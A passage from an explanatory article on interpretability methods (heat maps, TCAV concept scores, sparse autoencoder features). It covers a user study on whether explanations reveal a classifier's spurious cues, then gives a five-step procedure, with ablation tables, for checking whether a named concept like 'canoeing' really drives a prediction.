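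| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had concept scores and knew about the cues rejected the faulty model. Even users of heat maps and concept scores who did not know about the cues rated it a point lower than the sound model, but a neutral rating would not stop anyone from using it.

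TCAV scores only the concepts that a user thinks to test. In a related experiment with X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues could not distinguish a faulty model from a sound one by the models' scores for ordinary medical concepts. By contrast, a method with a large general vocabulary can list a cue that nobody thought to test. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious cue as one with no meaningful connection to the task, so it would look like an unrelated concept in such a list, and users who have learned to ignore unrelated concepts would miss it.

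Later work has questioned how general the negative result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues, in its subtitle, that some explanations may be effective. Newer tools also help users find cues without naming them first. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) ranks an SAE's features by how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Five PhD students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful but could not interpret some of the features. The trial was open-ended, so it did not measure whether they would find a planted cue.

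### Checking one suspicious concept

Someone with access to the model can investigate a word such as "canoeing" in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Look at other images that activate the feature, some strongly and some weakly. Cover the name, write down what the images share, and only then compare the two.
2. Compare the name's similarity to the feature with that of the next few words, and with the similarities of other features' names in the same model.
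3. Check whether the named thing is in the picture. Ask at least two people who have not seen the prediction, and mix the word with several others.
4. Subtract the feature's contribution from every class score and record how the gap between the top two classes changes.
5. Repeat the removal with other active features chosen at random. As a control for the name, show people the images from the first step with a random word from the vocabulary and ask whether it fits.

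For text models, Kerrigan and colleagues' tool covers the first step and also lets users test whether a feature responds to examples they type themselves. Participants sometimes could not reproduce a feature's behaviour this way, which suggests that either the feature or their understanding of it was poor.

The last step matters more than it may seem. These are the scores for the imaginary lagoon photograph when we remove one feature at a time.

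| Removed | "Natural lake" | "Lagoon" | Lead of "natural lake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.45 | 3.22 | +0.23 |
| canoeing | 1.65 | 2.82 | −1.17 |
| lake | 2.25 | 2.32 | −0.07 |
| trees | 2.70 | 2.72 | −0.02 |
| reflection | 2.95 | 2.92 | +0.03 |
| beach | 4.25 | 2.10 | +2.15 |

The two classes were almost tied, so removing any one of "canoeing", "lake" or "trees" changes the prediction to "lagoon". That change alone is therefore not strong evidence that "canoeing" was decisive. How far the gap between the classes moves is more informative. Removing "canoeing" moves it by 1.40, while removing "lake", "trees" or "reflection" moves it by 0.30 or less.

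TCAV has a similar control, which compares a concept's score with the scores of directions learned from random images. In the original experiments, "dotted" scored highly for zebras in one layer of a network, but this comparison ruled it out.

Each result supports a different conclusion.

| Result | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|
| The other images show canoes, but this one does not | The name is right and the detection is false. Expect the same error on similar lakes. |
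| The other images show calm water, with or without canoes | The name is wrong. Rename the feature and draw no conclusions about canoes. |
| The other images share nothing, or a random word fits equally well | No name is justified. Show the feature as unnamed, with its contribution. |
| The name barely beats the next words | The choice of word was nearly arbitrary. Try a larger vocabulary before interpreting it. |
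| Removal changes the gap no more than removing random features does | The feature had no special importance for this prediction, so its name matters little here. |
| Removal changes the gap much more | The prediction depends on the feature, and discarding the word would hide a real reason. Editing the picture can show what the feature responds to. |

The same steps work for a concept that looks sensible. Anyone who regularly relies on a method could run them on a random sample of its sensible-looking top concepts to estimate how many errors go unnoticed.
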